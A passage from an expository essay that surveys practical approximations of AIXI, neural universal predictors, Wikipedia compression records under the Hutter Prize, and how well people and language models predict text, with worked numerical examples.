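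They use a different argument to claim that current methods could reach superintelligence. They argue that training a large network to predict varied data is a limited form of universal prediction, and that it improves with scale. They call the theoretical arguments for this "neither complete nor conclusive". Whether they are right depends on how well real predictors and agents perform, which the upper bound can't determine.

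## Experiments with approximations that run

Programs based on AIXI's equation can run on ordinary computers, but only if they consider far fewer hypotheses than AIXI does and sample possible futures instead of evaluating all of them. Such programs have learned to play simple games, navigate small mazes and control a simulated epidemic, without reading any text. Neural networks are better suited to text. Researchers have trained some of them on the output of random programs, to make them predict roughly as Solomonoff induction would. Researchers have also measured how much more other networks can learn from a fixed text when computing power is not a constraint.

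*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented the first practical approximation of AIXI, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW. It is named after the Monte Carlo search it uses to choose actions and the context tree weighting it uses to make predictions.

### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting dates from the 1990s. Like AIXI, it mixes the predictions of many hypotheses and gives simpler ones more weight, but its hypotheses are small trees instead of programs. Each tree specifies how many of the most recent bits matter for predicting the next one, and this number can vary with what those bits are. For every case that it distinguishes, the tree counts the zeros and ones that have followed. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, its probability that the next bit is a one is

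$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

If the first bit of the sequence 0101010 is given, six bits remain to be predicted. Only two trees are possible if each prediction can use at most one previous bit. One uses no previous bits and treats all six as tosses of a single coin with an unknown bias. The other keeps separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1.

| Tree | Weight at the start | Probability it gave the six bits | Weight afterwards | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
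|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the past | 1/2 | 5/1024 | 1/21 | 1/2 |
| Looks back one bit | 1/2 | 100/1024 | 20/21 | 7/8 |

The second tree assigned probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6 to the three ones that followed zeros, and these multiply to 5/16. It assigned the same probabilities to the three zeros that followed ones, so its total is 25/256, or 100/1024. This is 20 times the other tree's total, so the second tree's weight becomes 20/21 and the other's becomes 1/21. The mixture's probability that the next bit is a one is 20/21 × 7/8 + 1/21 × 1/2 = 6/7.

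With a larger limit, the trees differ in size, and a tree whose shape takes $n$ bits to describe starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$. A limit of two bits allows 5 trees, three bits allows 26, and five bits allows 458,330. In some tests MC-AIXI-CTW used a limit of 96 bits, which allows too many trees to go through one by one.

Context tree weighting avoids this by storing a single large tree of counts, which works because the trees share most of their parts. At each branching point, the algorithm averages two options: looking no further back, or distinguishing one more bit. Combining these averages from the deepest level upwards gives exactly the same prediction as the full mixture, and a new bit changes only the 97 points along one path. MC-AIXI-CTW therefore applies Bayes' rule exactly, but over a very restricted set of hypotheses.

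The agent also adds its own actions to the stream of bits. The trees can use these as context but don't predict them.

### Searching by simulation

MC-AIXI-CTW plans each action by simulating a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures. In each simulation, it picks an action, draws a percept at random according to the predictor's probabilities, and repeats this up to a fixed horizon. It then adds up the rewards. The agent stores the average result for every action it has tried at every point it has reached, and uses these averages to guide later simulations.

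The search has to look mainly at promising actions without neglecting one that was merely unlucky in its first few simulations. It therefore picks the action with the highest score on

$$\text{average reward} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where the average is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $N$ is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, $n$ is the number that tried this action, and $C$ is a constant. Suppose $C$ is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through. Action A averaged 0.6 over 80 of them and action B averaged 0.5 over 20. A scores about 0.84 and B about 0.98, so the next simulation tries B. As the number of simulations grows, the averages converge to the values that a complete calculation up to the horizon would give.

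The agent's planning horizon was short, between 2 and 12 cycles depending on the task. An agent that plans only four cycles ahead can't account for most of the later rewards that exploring makes possible, so Veness and colleagues had their agent act at random with a probability that began at 90% or more and shrank over time.

### Results on small games

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small tasks without telling it the rules. In Tiger, for example, a pot of gold is behind one of two doors and a tiger is behind the other. Opening the door to the gold gives a reward of 10, opening the door to the tiger gives −100, and listening gives −1 but reports the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. The expected reward for opening a door is −45 without listening, −6.5 after one report, and about +6.7 after two reports that agree, so the agent must listen at least twice before it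 can expect to gain by opening a door.

The table gives the resources the agent needed to play optimally or nearly so.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger (the agent must also stand up first) | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 |
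| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 |

Kuhn poker uses three cards, and the most the agent could earn per round against its opponent was 1/18, or about 0.056. Five million cycles is a lot of practice for such a game. But the agent started without the knowledge a person brings to these games. It did not know what a card or a bet was, and in tic-tac-toe it had to learn from penalties which moves were legal.

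Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ. U-Tree starts by treating all situations alike and separates two of them when it finds that their rewards differ. Active-LZ builds its model with a file-compression method. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every task. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and couldn't play tic-tac-toe because it would have had to list every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree did well on most tasks but became so slow that 50,000 cycles took up to two days. Because U-Tree had no public version, Veness and colleagues wrote their own and had to make several design decisions themselves, although they tuned it separately for each task.

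The tasks tested learning more than planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler method that compares only first moves and plays at random after that, scores barely changed on six of the eight tasks. The score fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on rock-paper-scissors and from 3.97 to −0.97 on Extended Tiger.

These results show that the two main parts of AIXI's equation, a Bayesian mixture and a search over its predictions, can work together in a real program. They are weak evidence about AIXI's power, because the tasks were small enough for the restricted hypotheses to describe them well. Veness and colleagues also argue that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible in worlds where only a limited number of recent symbols matter and every mistake can be undone, though they concede the argument isn't fully rigorous.

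### Pac-Man with limited vision

The hardest test was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man in which the agent can't see the whole maze. In each cycle it receives 16 bits of observation, which cover the walls next to it, any ghost or food in a direct line of sight, whether food is within a few steps, and whether a power pill is active. It earns 10 points for each piece of food and 100 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 if a ghost catches it. The game has about $10^{60}$ possible states.

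The agent improved with more experience and with more simulations per move. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which is how good players score many points, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Nobody knows the best possible score for this version, and Veness and colleagues don't compare the agent with human players.

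### Why the agent did not scale

Better hardware wouldn't have been enough to take MC-AIXI-CTW from Pac-Man to Wikipedia, because both of its parts depend on the problem being small.

The predictor uses only recent bits. In Pac-Man, an action and the percept that follows take up 26 bits, so a context of 96 bits covers fewer than four cycles. In a text with eight bits per character, 96 bits hold only the last 12 characters, even if actions and rewards take up no space. Given "The capital of France is ", the predictor would use only "f France is ", which doesn't include the word "capital".

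Giving the trees a longer context adds little computing time but greatly increases the data they need. Suppose each bit of a sequence depends on the bit 20 places earlier, and the 19 bits in between are noise. A tree has to branch on all the noise bits to reach the relevant one, which creates about a million separate cases, and it must learn the same rule again in each. A program can encode the rule once, in perhaps a few dozen bits, so AIXI would find it almost immediately, whereas context tree weighting would need millions of observations. Encyclopedias contain many connections between passages separated by long stretches of irrelevant text.

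The search has a similar weakness, because it tries every available action once before it tries any of them again. With 1,000 possible actions, 500 simulations would cover at most half of them. An agent that had to write a 20-character reply from an alphabet of 27 would have about $4 \times 10^{28}$ replies to consider. Choosing one character at a time would keep the number of actions small but require a horizon of 20 cycles, longer than any that Veness and colleagues used.

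Learning can do some of this work. Veness and colleagues trained a context tree to predict the search's own choices and used its predictions in place of random moves, which improved the agent's performance in the cheese maze. Self-AIXI takes this idea further, and *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes it as a way to approximate AIXI's policy without exhaustive search. A better search would still be limited by the quality of the predictions it relies on. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

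### AIXI and its rivals in small mazes

The theorems about exploration describe long-run behavior and say little about how agents behave in the first few hundred cycles. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) tested this early behavior with AIXIjs, an open-source program that runs approximations of AIXI and several of its variants in mazes on a square grid.

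In most of the tests, a 10 × 10 maze contained one dispenser, which gave the agent 100 points with 75% probability whenever the agent stood on it. The agent lost 1 point for each step onto an empty tile and 10 points for each collision with a wall. The dispenser looked like any other tile. The agent simulated 600 futures before each move and planned six cycles ahead.

Even here, a general set of hypotheses was too large to compute with. A 6 × 6 grid with only two kinds of tile has $2^{36}$, or about 70 billion, possible layouts. Aslanides and colleagues therefore gave the agent one of two much narrower models. In the first, the agent knew everything about the maze except which of the 100 tiles held the dispenser. In the second, it didn't know where the walls were, or how many dispensers there were and how good they were, but it treated each tile as independent of the others, which let it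 update its beliefs quickly.

AIXI received more reward with the second model, although it started with less information. It had more to discover, so it explored more and was less likely to get stuck. With both models it practically stopped exploring after about 150 cycles. In a larger maze with several dispensers, it kept using a mediocre one and never found the best. Orseau's theorem predicts this behavior.

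Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly chosen hypothesis at a time, has a better long-run guarantee than AIXI but did worse in these mazes. One reason is that when it picks the hypothesis that the dispenser is on a certain tile, it goes there and waits for a whole planning period, even though three cycles without a payment would have a probability of only 1.6% if the hypothesis were true. It also fails when the chosen tile is more than six steps away, because the planner then calculates no benefit from moving towards it. The gap narrowed when Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents the same computing time per move, since planning with one hypothesis takes less computation than planning with the entire mixture.

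Another agent, which always acted on the simplest hypothesis that its observations hadn't ruled out, beat AIXI in mazes without randomness. AIXI gave all tiles the same starting weight in these mazes. The researchers listed the tiles in order from the agent's starting corner and counted earlier ones as simpler, so this agent searched nearby tiles first. Its success came largely from that ordering, a small example of how much the choice of prior matters in practice.

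Six cycles is a very short horizon, because with the discount factor of 0.99 used in the tests, the next six cycles carry only about 6% of the total weight of future rewards. The real AIXI would plan over all future rewards, so some failures in these tests are due to the planner. The experiments are better evidence about how AIXI's behavior depends on its hypotheses than about how well AIXI would perform.

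Scaling up this kind of search takes a lot of computation. A decision with 600 simulations, six cycles, 100 hypotheses and five actions takes up to 1.8 million steps, and that number grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses.

### Questions in place of recent bits

Veness and colleagues suggested replacing the recent bits in a context tree with yes-or-no questions about the entire history. A question such as "Has the infection rate risen over the last ten days?" can refer to events far in the past without the tree needing a separate branch for everything that happened in between. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built such an agent in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022).

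People write the rules that generate the questions in a formal logical language. The program then selects the questions that help predict rewards, and a version of context tree weighting mixes all the models it can build from them. On four simple tasks, the agent did at least as well as two older methods that chose from the same questions.

The main experiment simulated an epidemic spreading through a network of 1,133 people and 5,451 connections, built from records of who emailed whom. The agent saw only the results of unreliable tests. At each step it could do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the population or quarantine part of it. Infections and interventions both reduced the agent's reward, and ending the epidemic earned a large bonus. With weak vaccines, the agent learned to quarantine people almost constantly. With strong ones, it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine at selected moments.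 The two older methods did not improve with practice.

The agent also kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, although further doses had no effect. It couldn't have learned otherwise, because none of its 1,489 questions contained the necessary information. When Yang-Zhao and colleagues replaced their method of selecting questions with a standard one, the agent's rewards did not improve and even fell. Much of the agent's ability therefore came from the people who designed the questions. The paper presents the results as strong evidence that AIXI can lead to useful agents. This seems too generous, since on the epidemic the agent was compared only with two decision-tree methods, both of which failed completely.

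A successor, DynamicHedgeAIXI, accepts new models from a human operator while it is running and can discard old ones when it runs out of space. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), who introduced it in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, point out that every earlier approximation had a set of models fixed in advance. If none of those models fits the world, more data can't correct the error.

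A new model has no record of past predictions, so the agent treats it as if it had predicted exactly as well as the agent itself up to that point. Suppose the agent's total log loss is 600 bits when the model arrives. The model's starting weight is its prior weight multiplied by $2^{-600}$, which makes it comparable to the weights of the existing models. If the new model's log loss is then one bit lower per cycle than each of theirs, its weight relative to theirs doubles every cycle. Yang-Zhao and colleagues report that the agent adapted quickly to helpful new models, including in epidemic control, and in 2023 they called the agent the richest direct approximation of AIXI so far.

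DynamicHedgeAIXI evaluates its models only by how well they predict rewards. Like AIQI, it would therefore have no basis for favoring models that capture Wikipedia's content if it read the text with a constant reward. An operator also could not inject Wikipedia as knowledge, because the agent accepts only formal models, and most of the difficulty lies in turning an encyclopedia into formal models.

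### Networks trained on random programs

Another approach to universal prediction is to train a neural network. Solomonoff's distribution is incomputable, but one can easily sample from something close to it by feeding random bits to a universal machine and recording the output. A network that learns to predict many such outputs should approximate the distribution's predictions. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024).

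In each round of training, the computer generates a random program, runs it for a limited number of steps, and trains the network to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it. The network is given only the output, not the program. If 900 out of 1,000 outputs that begin with 0101 continue with a 0, the network minimizes its log loss by giving 0 a probability of 90% after 0101. Solomonoff induction would give roughly the same probability, because random bits produce short programs more often than long ones. Programs are compared during training, so the finished network can make each prediction quickly.

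Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that this procedure converges to Solomonoff induction if the limits on program length, running time and output length all grow without bound. The proof also assumes that the network can represent the right predictions and that training finds them, which they call unrealistic.

Most random programs do nothing interesting. The researchers adjusted the probabilities of the instructions in their programming language, which produced interesting programs 137 times as often. They proved that the result is still a universal prior, but for a different reference machine. In practice, the researchers therefore choose the reference machine partly to make training efficient.

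The researchers trained several kinds of network in three sizes. These included Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. Besides the random programs, they used two simpler kinds of data. One was sequences generated by random context trees, for which the best possible predictor is known to be context tree weighting. The test covered 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, with trees that looked back up to 24 symbols. Larger networks did better in every design, and the largest Transformer and LSTM matched the optimal predictor, although neither had Bayes' rule programmed into it. The LSTMs continued to predict well on sequences four times as long as those in training.

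This is good evidence that a network can learn to behave like a Bayesian mixture. For random programs the evidence is indirect, because nobody can compute the ideal predictions to compare with the network's. Larger networks performed better, and large Transformers trained on random programs could apply what they had learned to other tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned reusable universal patterns. But a network that had learned only a few dozen common patterns, such as repetition, counting and copying, could also apply them to other tasks while being far from universal.

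Legg's theorem, which limits how general a predictor of a given complexity can be, also applies to trained networks. A Transformer also performs a fixed amount of computation for each symbol, which rules out slow calculations such as factoring a very large number. The sequences of 256 symbols are far shorter than a billion bytes of text.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) continues this work by examining how robust these learned predictors are. For the claim about Wikipedia, the most informative experiment would be to train a large network on random programs alone, give it the text of Wikipedia, and compare it with a network that started from random weights. This would separate the effect of a preference for simple programs from the effect of the text.

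### More computation on the same data

AIXI has unlimited computing power, but the claim limits its training data to Wikipedia. Researchers can imitate this by keeping the data fixed and increasing the computation.

Veness and colleagues did a version of this for planning. They let their agent learn from a fixed amount of experience, 50,000 cycles for most tasks, and then varied the number of simulations per move. On most tasks, 1,000 simulations were enough to perform well. Tiger and Extended Tiger required more because they depend more on planning. The extra computation in this test improves the agent's decisions but doesn't change the predictions they are based on, whereas the claim about Wikipedia depends mainly on how far computation can improve the predictions.

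In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and two colleagues at Stanford limited language models to 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text and studied how well the models could predict new text if computing power were unlimited. At about four bytes per token, enwik9 is roughly 250 million tokens, so the amount of text is close to the amount in the claim.

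The obvious ways to use more computation are to train a larger network and to go through the text more often. Both helped at first, but then the networks began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting anything new. Much stronger weight decay, which constantly pulls a network's weights towards zero, countered this by discouraging memorisation. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger networks were always better, but the improvements shrank in a regular way, so the researchers could estimate the result for an infinitely large network.

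Training several networks independently and averaging their predictions lowered the estimated limit further. Combining all the improvements gave an estimated limit that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match. A single network an eighth of the group's size, trained to imitate the group, kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

Returns to computation level off for any one method, but the level depends on the method. Averaging multiple networks beat the limit for a single infinitely large network on the same text, so the text contained more than the single network could learn from it. The gain from averaging is suggestive because Solomonoff induction also averages over many explanations, but a handful of similar networks is a very small sample of all programs.

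Experiments of this kind can show that a text can teach more than was previously known, but they cannot establish the maximum, because a better method may always exist. They are relevant to AIXI because the dominance bound covers any short training program that starts without stored weights and predicts the text as it goes.

A fivefold gain is also small compared with the differences in training data between real systems. A model trained on ten trillion tokens has seen about 40,000 times as much text as enwik9 contains. If the gain carried over to Wikipedia, the model would still have the equivalent of about 8,000 times as much text. To match the model from enwik9 alone, AIXI would have to extract vastly more information from each sentence than any method in these experiments did, and the text would have to contain that much information.

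## What Wikipedia compressors and language models show

Compression programs can now store enwik9, a billion-byte file of Wikipedia text, in less than 90 million bytes. These records and tests of human readers are the best evidence that AIXI would be superhuman at predicting Wikipedia's text. Language models can do much more than predict text, but they learned from far more than Wikipedia, so their abilities are weak evidence of what an agent could gain from Wikipedia alone.

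### How a predictor becomes a compressor

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. It assigns each possible text an interval between 0 and 1, as wide as the probability the predictor gives that text. To compress a text, it stores a number inside that text's interval. More probable texts have wider intervals, so their numbers need fewer digits.

Suppose a predictor for a three-letter alphabet always gives "a" a probability of 1/2 and "b" and "c" 1/4 each. To encode "ab", the coder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and assigns "a" the half from 0 to 0.5. It then divides that half in the same proportions, which gives "b" the part from 0.25 to 0.375. The three binary digits 010 identify this part exactly. The predictor's total log loss is also three bits, 1 for "a" and 2 for "b". For a text of any length, an archive made this way is at most about two bits longer than the predictor's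 total log loss.

To unpack the archive, the decoder runs the same predictor. If the stored number lies between 0 and 0.5, the decoder writes "a" and divides that half again to find the next letter. The predictor can learn from each letter, as long as the decoder's copy learns exactly the same things. A single rounding difference could make the decoder write a wrong letter and garble everything after it.

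### The Hutter Prize

Hutter has funded a prize for compressing Wikipedia since 2006. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the prize is meant to encourage intelligent compressors as a path to general AI. The contest first used enwik8, a file of 100 million bytes, and moved to the larger enwik9 in 2020. Both files come from the English Wikipedia dump of 3 March 2006, which is 4.8 GB uncompressed according to Mahoney's *About the Test Data* (2006). Even enwik9 is only about a fifth of that dump.

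The Hutter Prize rules allow 10 GB of memory, 100 GB of disk space and no graphics processors. The time limit depends on the speed of the machine and is about 49 hours on one core of the organisers' laptop. A new record must be at least 1% smaller than the old one, and the award is €500,000 times the percentage reduction.

The contest counts the size of the archive plus the program that unpacks it. Without this rule, a contestant could hide the whole encyclopedia in the unpacking program and submit an empty archive. Stored neural network weights also add to the total. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* explains that a network can avoid this by starting untrained and learning from the text as it unpacks it. The program then contains only the code for learning, and the decoder rebuilds the weights. Such a program is a real version of the one-megabyte learning program in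 the earlier calculation of AIXI's regret.

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who worked on the early record-setting programs, runs a separate ranking, the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, without the prize's limits on time and hardware. In March 2026, the top program was nncp, which uses a neural network. The nncp archive is 106.63 MB, and the program that unpacks it is 0.63 MB.

The table lists the prize records, then three results from the open benchmark. Nearly every character in these files takes one byte, so bits per byte and bits per character are nearly equal.

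| Date | Program | File | Total size (million bytes) | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | paq8f (starting point) | enwik8 | 18.32 | 1.47 |
| September 2006 | paq8hp5 | enwik8 | 17.07 | 1.37 |
| May 2007 | paq8hp12 | enwik8 | 16.48 | 1.32 |
| May 2009 | decomp8 | enwik8 | 15.95 | 1.28 |
| November 2017 | phda9 | enwik8 | 15.28 | 1.22 |
| July 2019 | phda9v1.8 (starting point) | enwik9 | 116.67 | 0.933 |
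| May 2021 | starlit | enwik9 | 115.35 | 0.923 |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | enwik9 | 114.16 | 0.913 |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | enwik9 | 112.58 | 0.901 |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | enwik9 | 110.79 | 0.886 |
| Leading in March 2026 | nncp v3.2 (open benchmark) | enwik9 | 107.26 | 0.858 |
| October 2026 | tufazip (open benchmark) | enwik9 | 105.39 | 0.843 |
| Listed in November 2026 | cmix-neif 2.0 (open benchmark) | enwik9 | 89.35 | 0.715 |

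The jump between the two files is mostly due to their length, because a program that learns as it reads predicts better later on. The cmix program, version 21, needed 1.17 bits per character for enwik8. If it did equally well on that part when compressing enwik9, it needed only 0.83 for the remaining 900 million characters. (Some of the later articles may also be easier to predict.)

Compression of enwik9 improved slowly until 2026. The prize record fell by 5% between 2019 and 2024, whereas the lowest total in Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* is 17% below the leading entry of March 2026. The smallest possible size is the file's Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute, but a drop this large within eight months suggests that it is still some way below the current total.

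Given the latest figure, AIXI's predictor would have a total log loss on enwik9 of at most 715 million bits plus the constant for the reference machine.

### How the record-setting programs work

Most leading programs combine many small predictors. One might look at the last five letters, another at the previous word, and a third at the same column in the row above. Bellard (2019), in *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks*, noted that the best compressors of the time used neural networks mainly to mix the statistics from hand-written models like these.

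The usual way to combine predictions is to multiply their odds. If one predictor gives the next bit an 80% chance of being a one (odds of 4 to 1) and another gives it 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1), the combined odds are 6 to 1, or about 86%. After each bit, the mixer gives more influence to the predictors that have been reliable in similar places. This resembles AIXI's weighting of programs, except that the mixer uses a few hundred hand-written predictors instead of all programs, and a predictor can regain influence after a run of poor predictions.

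Mahoney's list also includes a program that uses context tree weighting, the prediction method of MC-AIXI-CTW. It compresses enwik9 to 212 million bytes, or 1.70 bits per character. So the method with the clearest theoretical link to AIXI needs more than twice as much space as the best messy combination.

Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) uses only a Transformer, with 163 million weights. It starts from a small network that he trained beforehand and compressed to 4.33 MB. The program copies two layers of the small network to fill all twelve layers of the full one, and the copies then learn separately as it works through the file. Tom's Hardware reports that compression takes about a week on two high-end graphics processors, and that decompression takes just as long.

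The starter helps only if it saves more space than it occupies. Without pretrained weights, the total was 105.98 MB, so pretraining saved only 0.6 MB. A larger starter with six layers shrank the archive itself to 99.17 MB, but its weights made the total larger than with no starter. A bigger main network did not always help either, as one with 267 million weights did slightly worse than one with 188 million.

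Such results raise the question of whether the programs are learning about the world or only about enwik9. Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's fx2-cmix Wins 7950€ Hutter Prize Award!*, argues that the limit to one ordinary processor forces contestants to find generally useful algorithms. But Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that some recent entries are heavily fitted to enwik9, and asks whether compressors learn syntax, semantics or merely formatting. The tuning has become so fine that the prize submission *cmix-obias* includes a tiny correction network with 23,002 bytes of pretrained weights, which is worth including only if it saves more than 23,002 bytes on this one file.

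Tuning doesn't weaken the bound on AIXI's loss, because the total size already includes the tuned code. But it makes the compression records a poorer guide to how well the same programs would predict an unseen article.

### How well people predict text

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how well people predict English text in his 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. He showed people a passage and had them guess the next letter until they got it right. Someone who guessed in exactly the same way could reconstruct the passage from the number of guesses at each position. If the first guess were right three times out of four and the second were right the rest of the time, the record of guesses would take about 0.81 bits per letter.

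Shannon used people's guesses of the next letter to estimate that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the reader can see the previous 100 letters. The range is wide because guesses show only the order in which a reader ranks the letters, not how sure the reader is. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter instead. Bets serve as probabilities, so they give a person's log loss directly. The result was about 1.3 bits per letter.

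The 1.3 from the experiments with people and the best compressor's 0.715 were measured on different kinds of text, so they don't show that the compressor predicts better than people. The experiments used ordinary prose written with 26 letters and a space, whereas enwik9 also has capitals, punctuation, numbers, tables and formatting codes. Some of this extra material is easy to predict, such as formatting codes, and some is hard, such as the population of a small town. People also never had the chance to study a billion characters of Wikipedia's formatting before betting on it.

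*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), by Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues, makes a fairer comparison by testing people and language models on the same web text. In one experiment people guessed the next token, and in another they gave probabilities, from which the researchers estimated their log loss. In both, people did consistently worse than even GPT-3 Ada, a small language model from 2020. Many tokens are fragments of words, which are awkward for people to predict, and practised volunteers might have done better. But the models were far from the strongest of their day, so practice would have had to help a great deal.

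These results make the weakest reading of the claim very likely. A short program that learns only from Wikipedia predicts it at well under one bit per character, and AIXI can't do much worse than that program. Being certain would require a test in which people bet on the next character of enwik9 itself, with time to get used to the formatting. It would be surprising if they scored below 0.715 bits per character.

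### Why beating people at prediction isn't enough

The Hutter Prize organisers' *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* argues that enwik9 contains about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult has, so a compressor that beats a human on it should be smarter than the human. It adds that most people would agree that a system that outperforms humans in human environments is general AI.

GPT-3 Ada is a counterexample to the first part of this argument. It was better than people at predicting text but plainly worse at answering questions, following an argument or writing a sensible page. The compressors are even narrower, since they can't hold a conversation.

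This is because an average over all characters gives little weight to the hard ones. The contest's example is a paragraph about HTML with twelve missing words. Someone who knows no English could fill in a few by copying words from nearby. Others require grammar, and one requires counting the items in a list. Only a reader who knows markup languages could fill in the name of a technical standard. The score includes all twelve words along with the thousands of easy letters around them.

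If one character in 10,000 required real reasoning to predict well, and reasoning saved 10 bits each time, the total saving over enwik9 would be 125,000 bytes, or an average of 0.001 bits per character. That is far less than the improvement of about 1.1 million bytes required for a new prize record. A program that had mastered all this reasoning would still need other improvements to win, while a better model of how editors format tables might be enough.

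People are also bad at assigning accurate probabilities to unimportant alternatives, a skill that improves the score. A reader has no reason to care whether "however" is 3% or 6% likely to begin the next sentence, but for a program, the small gains from getting this right add up over a million predictions.

As current programs show, predicting text better than people do doesn't establish that AIXI would make better inferences. But AIXI would go beyond the easy regularities, because any piece of reasoning that saves more bits than it takes to write down increases a program's weight, including one that saves just 125,000 bytes out of 89 million. The organisers' claim is better supported for the "ultimate compressor" than for one that merely beats a human.

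### Language models as compressors

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind used language models with arithmetic coding to compress enwik9. They reported each result with and without the model's weights counted in the compressed size.

| Model | Size without weights (% of enwik9) | Size with weights (% of enwik9) |
|---|---|---|
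| Transformer, 3.2 million weights, trained on enwik8 | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |
| gzip, an ordinary compression program | 32.3 | 32.3 |

The largest model had by far the lowest log loss, at 0.66 bits per character. But it takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight, so sending the file with the model would mean transmitting 140 times as much data as the original file. The model also compressed images and recorded speech better than programs designed for them, although most of its training data was text.

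The column that leaves out the weights measures how well a model predicts text. Working out how much of its success comes from this file requires counting the weights, because the model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of other text, quite possibly including Wikipedia articles.

The compressor cmix-neif needs 0.715 bits per character, counting both its code and the archive, while the 70-billion-weight model needs 0.66, not counting its weights. The compressor's total is under 90 MB, within about 6 MB of the model's result, although the model was trained on thousands of times more text. The comparison favors the compressor somewhat, because Delétang and colleagues cut the file into pieces of 2,048 bytes and the model started each piece with no memory of the last. Even so, a program seems able to learn from Wikipedia most of what it needs to predict Wikipedia. File sizes can't show whether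 the missing 6 MB consists of trivia or of the knowledge that makes a language model useful.

### Pretraining as approximate Solomonoff induction

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model adjusts its weights to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Some researchers see this as a rough version of Solomonoff induction.

OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam explained this view in April 2025, in a recorded conversation with Sam Altman and two colleagues about training GPT-4.5. He described Solomonoff induction as the ideal form of intelligence and said that pretraining approximates it by searching for a short program that explains everything people have written.

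As with the Hutter Prize, a network with a trillion weights can be part of a short program for its training data, because the weights don't have to be stored. If a company trains a network in one pass over 10 trillion tokens, about 40 TB of text, with an average log loss of 3 bits per token over the whole run, arithmetic coding could store the text in 3.75 TB. Besides that file, a decoder would need only the training code, perhaps a megabyte, and could rebuild the weights by repeating the training. The file and the code together form a program that reproduces the data in less than a tenth of their original size.

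A good learner by this standard learns quickly, because every bit of loss early in training adds to the total. A larger network that reaches a low loss sooner gives a shorter description of the text, even though its weights take up more space.

Language models only partly resemble Solomonoff induction, which averages over all programs that fit the data. Training instead adjusts one network step by step and can get stuck with a poor explanation. The network also does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it can't represent the slow programs that Solomonoff induction includes.

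A more basic objection is that pretraining resembles only half of AIXI. A pretrained network outputs probabilities for the next token. It has no rewards and doesn't compare plans, so at most it approximates the mixture of programs in AIXI's equation, not the chain of sums and maxima used to choose actions. If the theory is right about pretraining, it supports the claim that an ideal predictor would learn a great deal from text, but not the claim that an ideal agent would know how to act after reading it.

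AI companies use a separate step, reinforcement learning, to train models to act. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the procedure in *The data black hole at the center of AI* in June 2026. The model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, a program picks out the successful attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those. He regards this as a way of manufacturing data.

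The procedure works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. A model that succeeds once in a billion attempts will almost certainly fail all 1,000 and have nothing to learn from. Pretraining makes successes frequent enough. AIXI's definition likewise implies that reading can make later practice much shorter without replacing it.

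### What the abilities of current models can and can't show

Language models now outperform most experts at some demanding tasks. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the strongest models have improved considerably since. These results might seem to show that predicting human text can produce superhuman ability, as the claim about AIXI implies.

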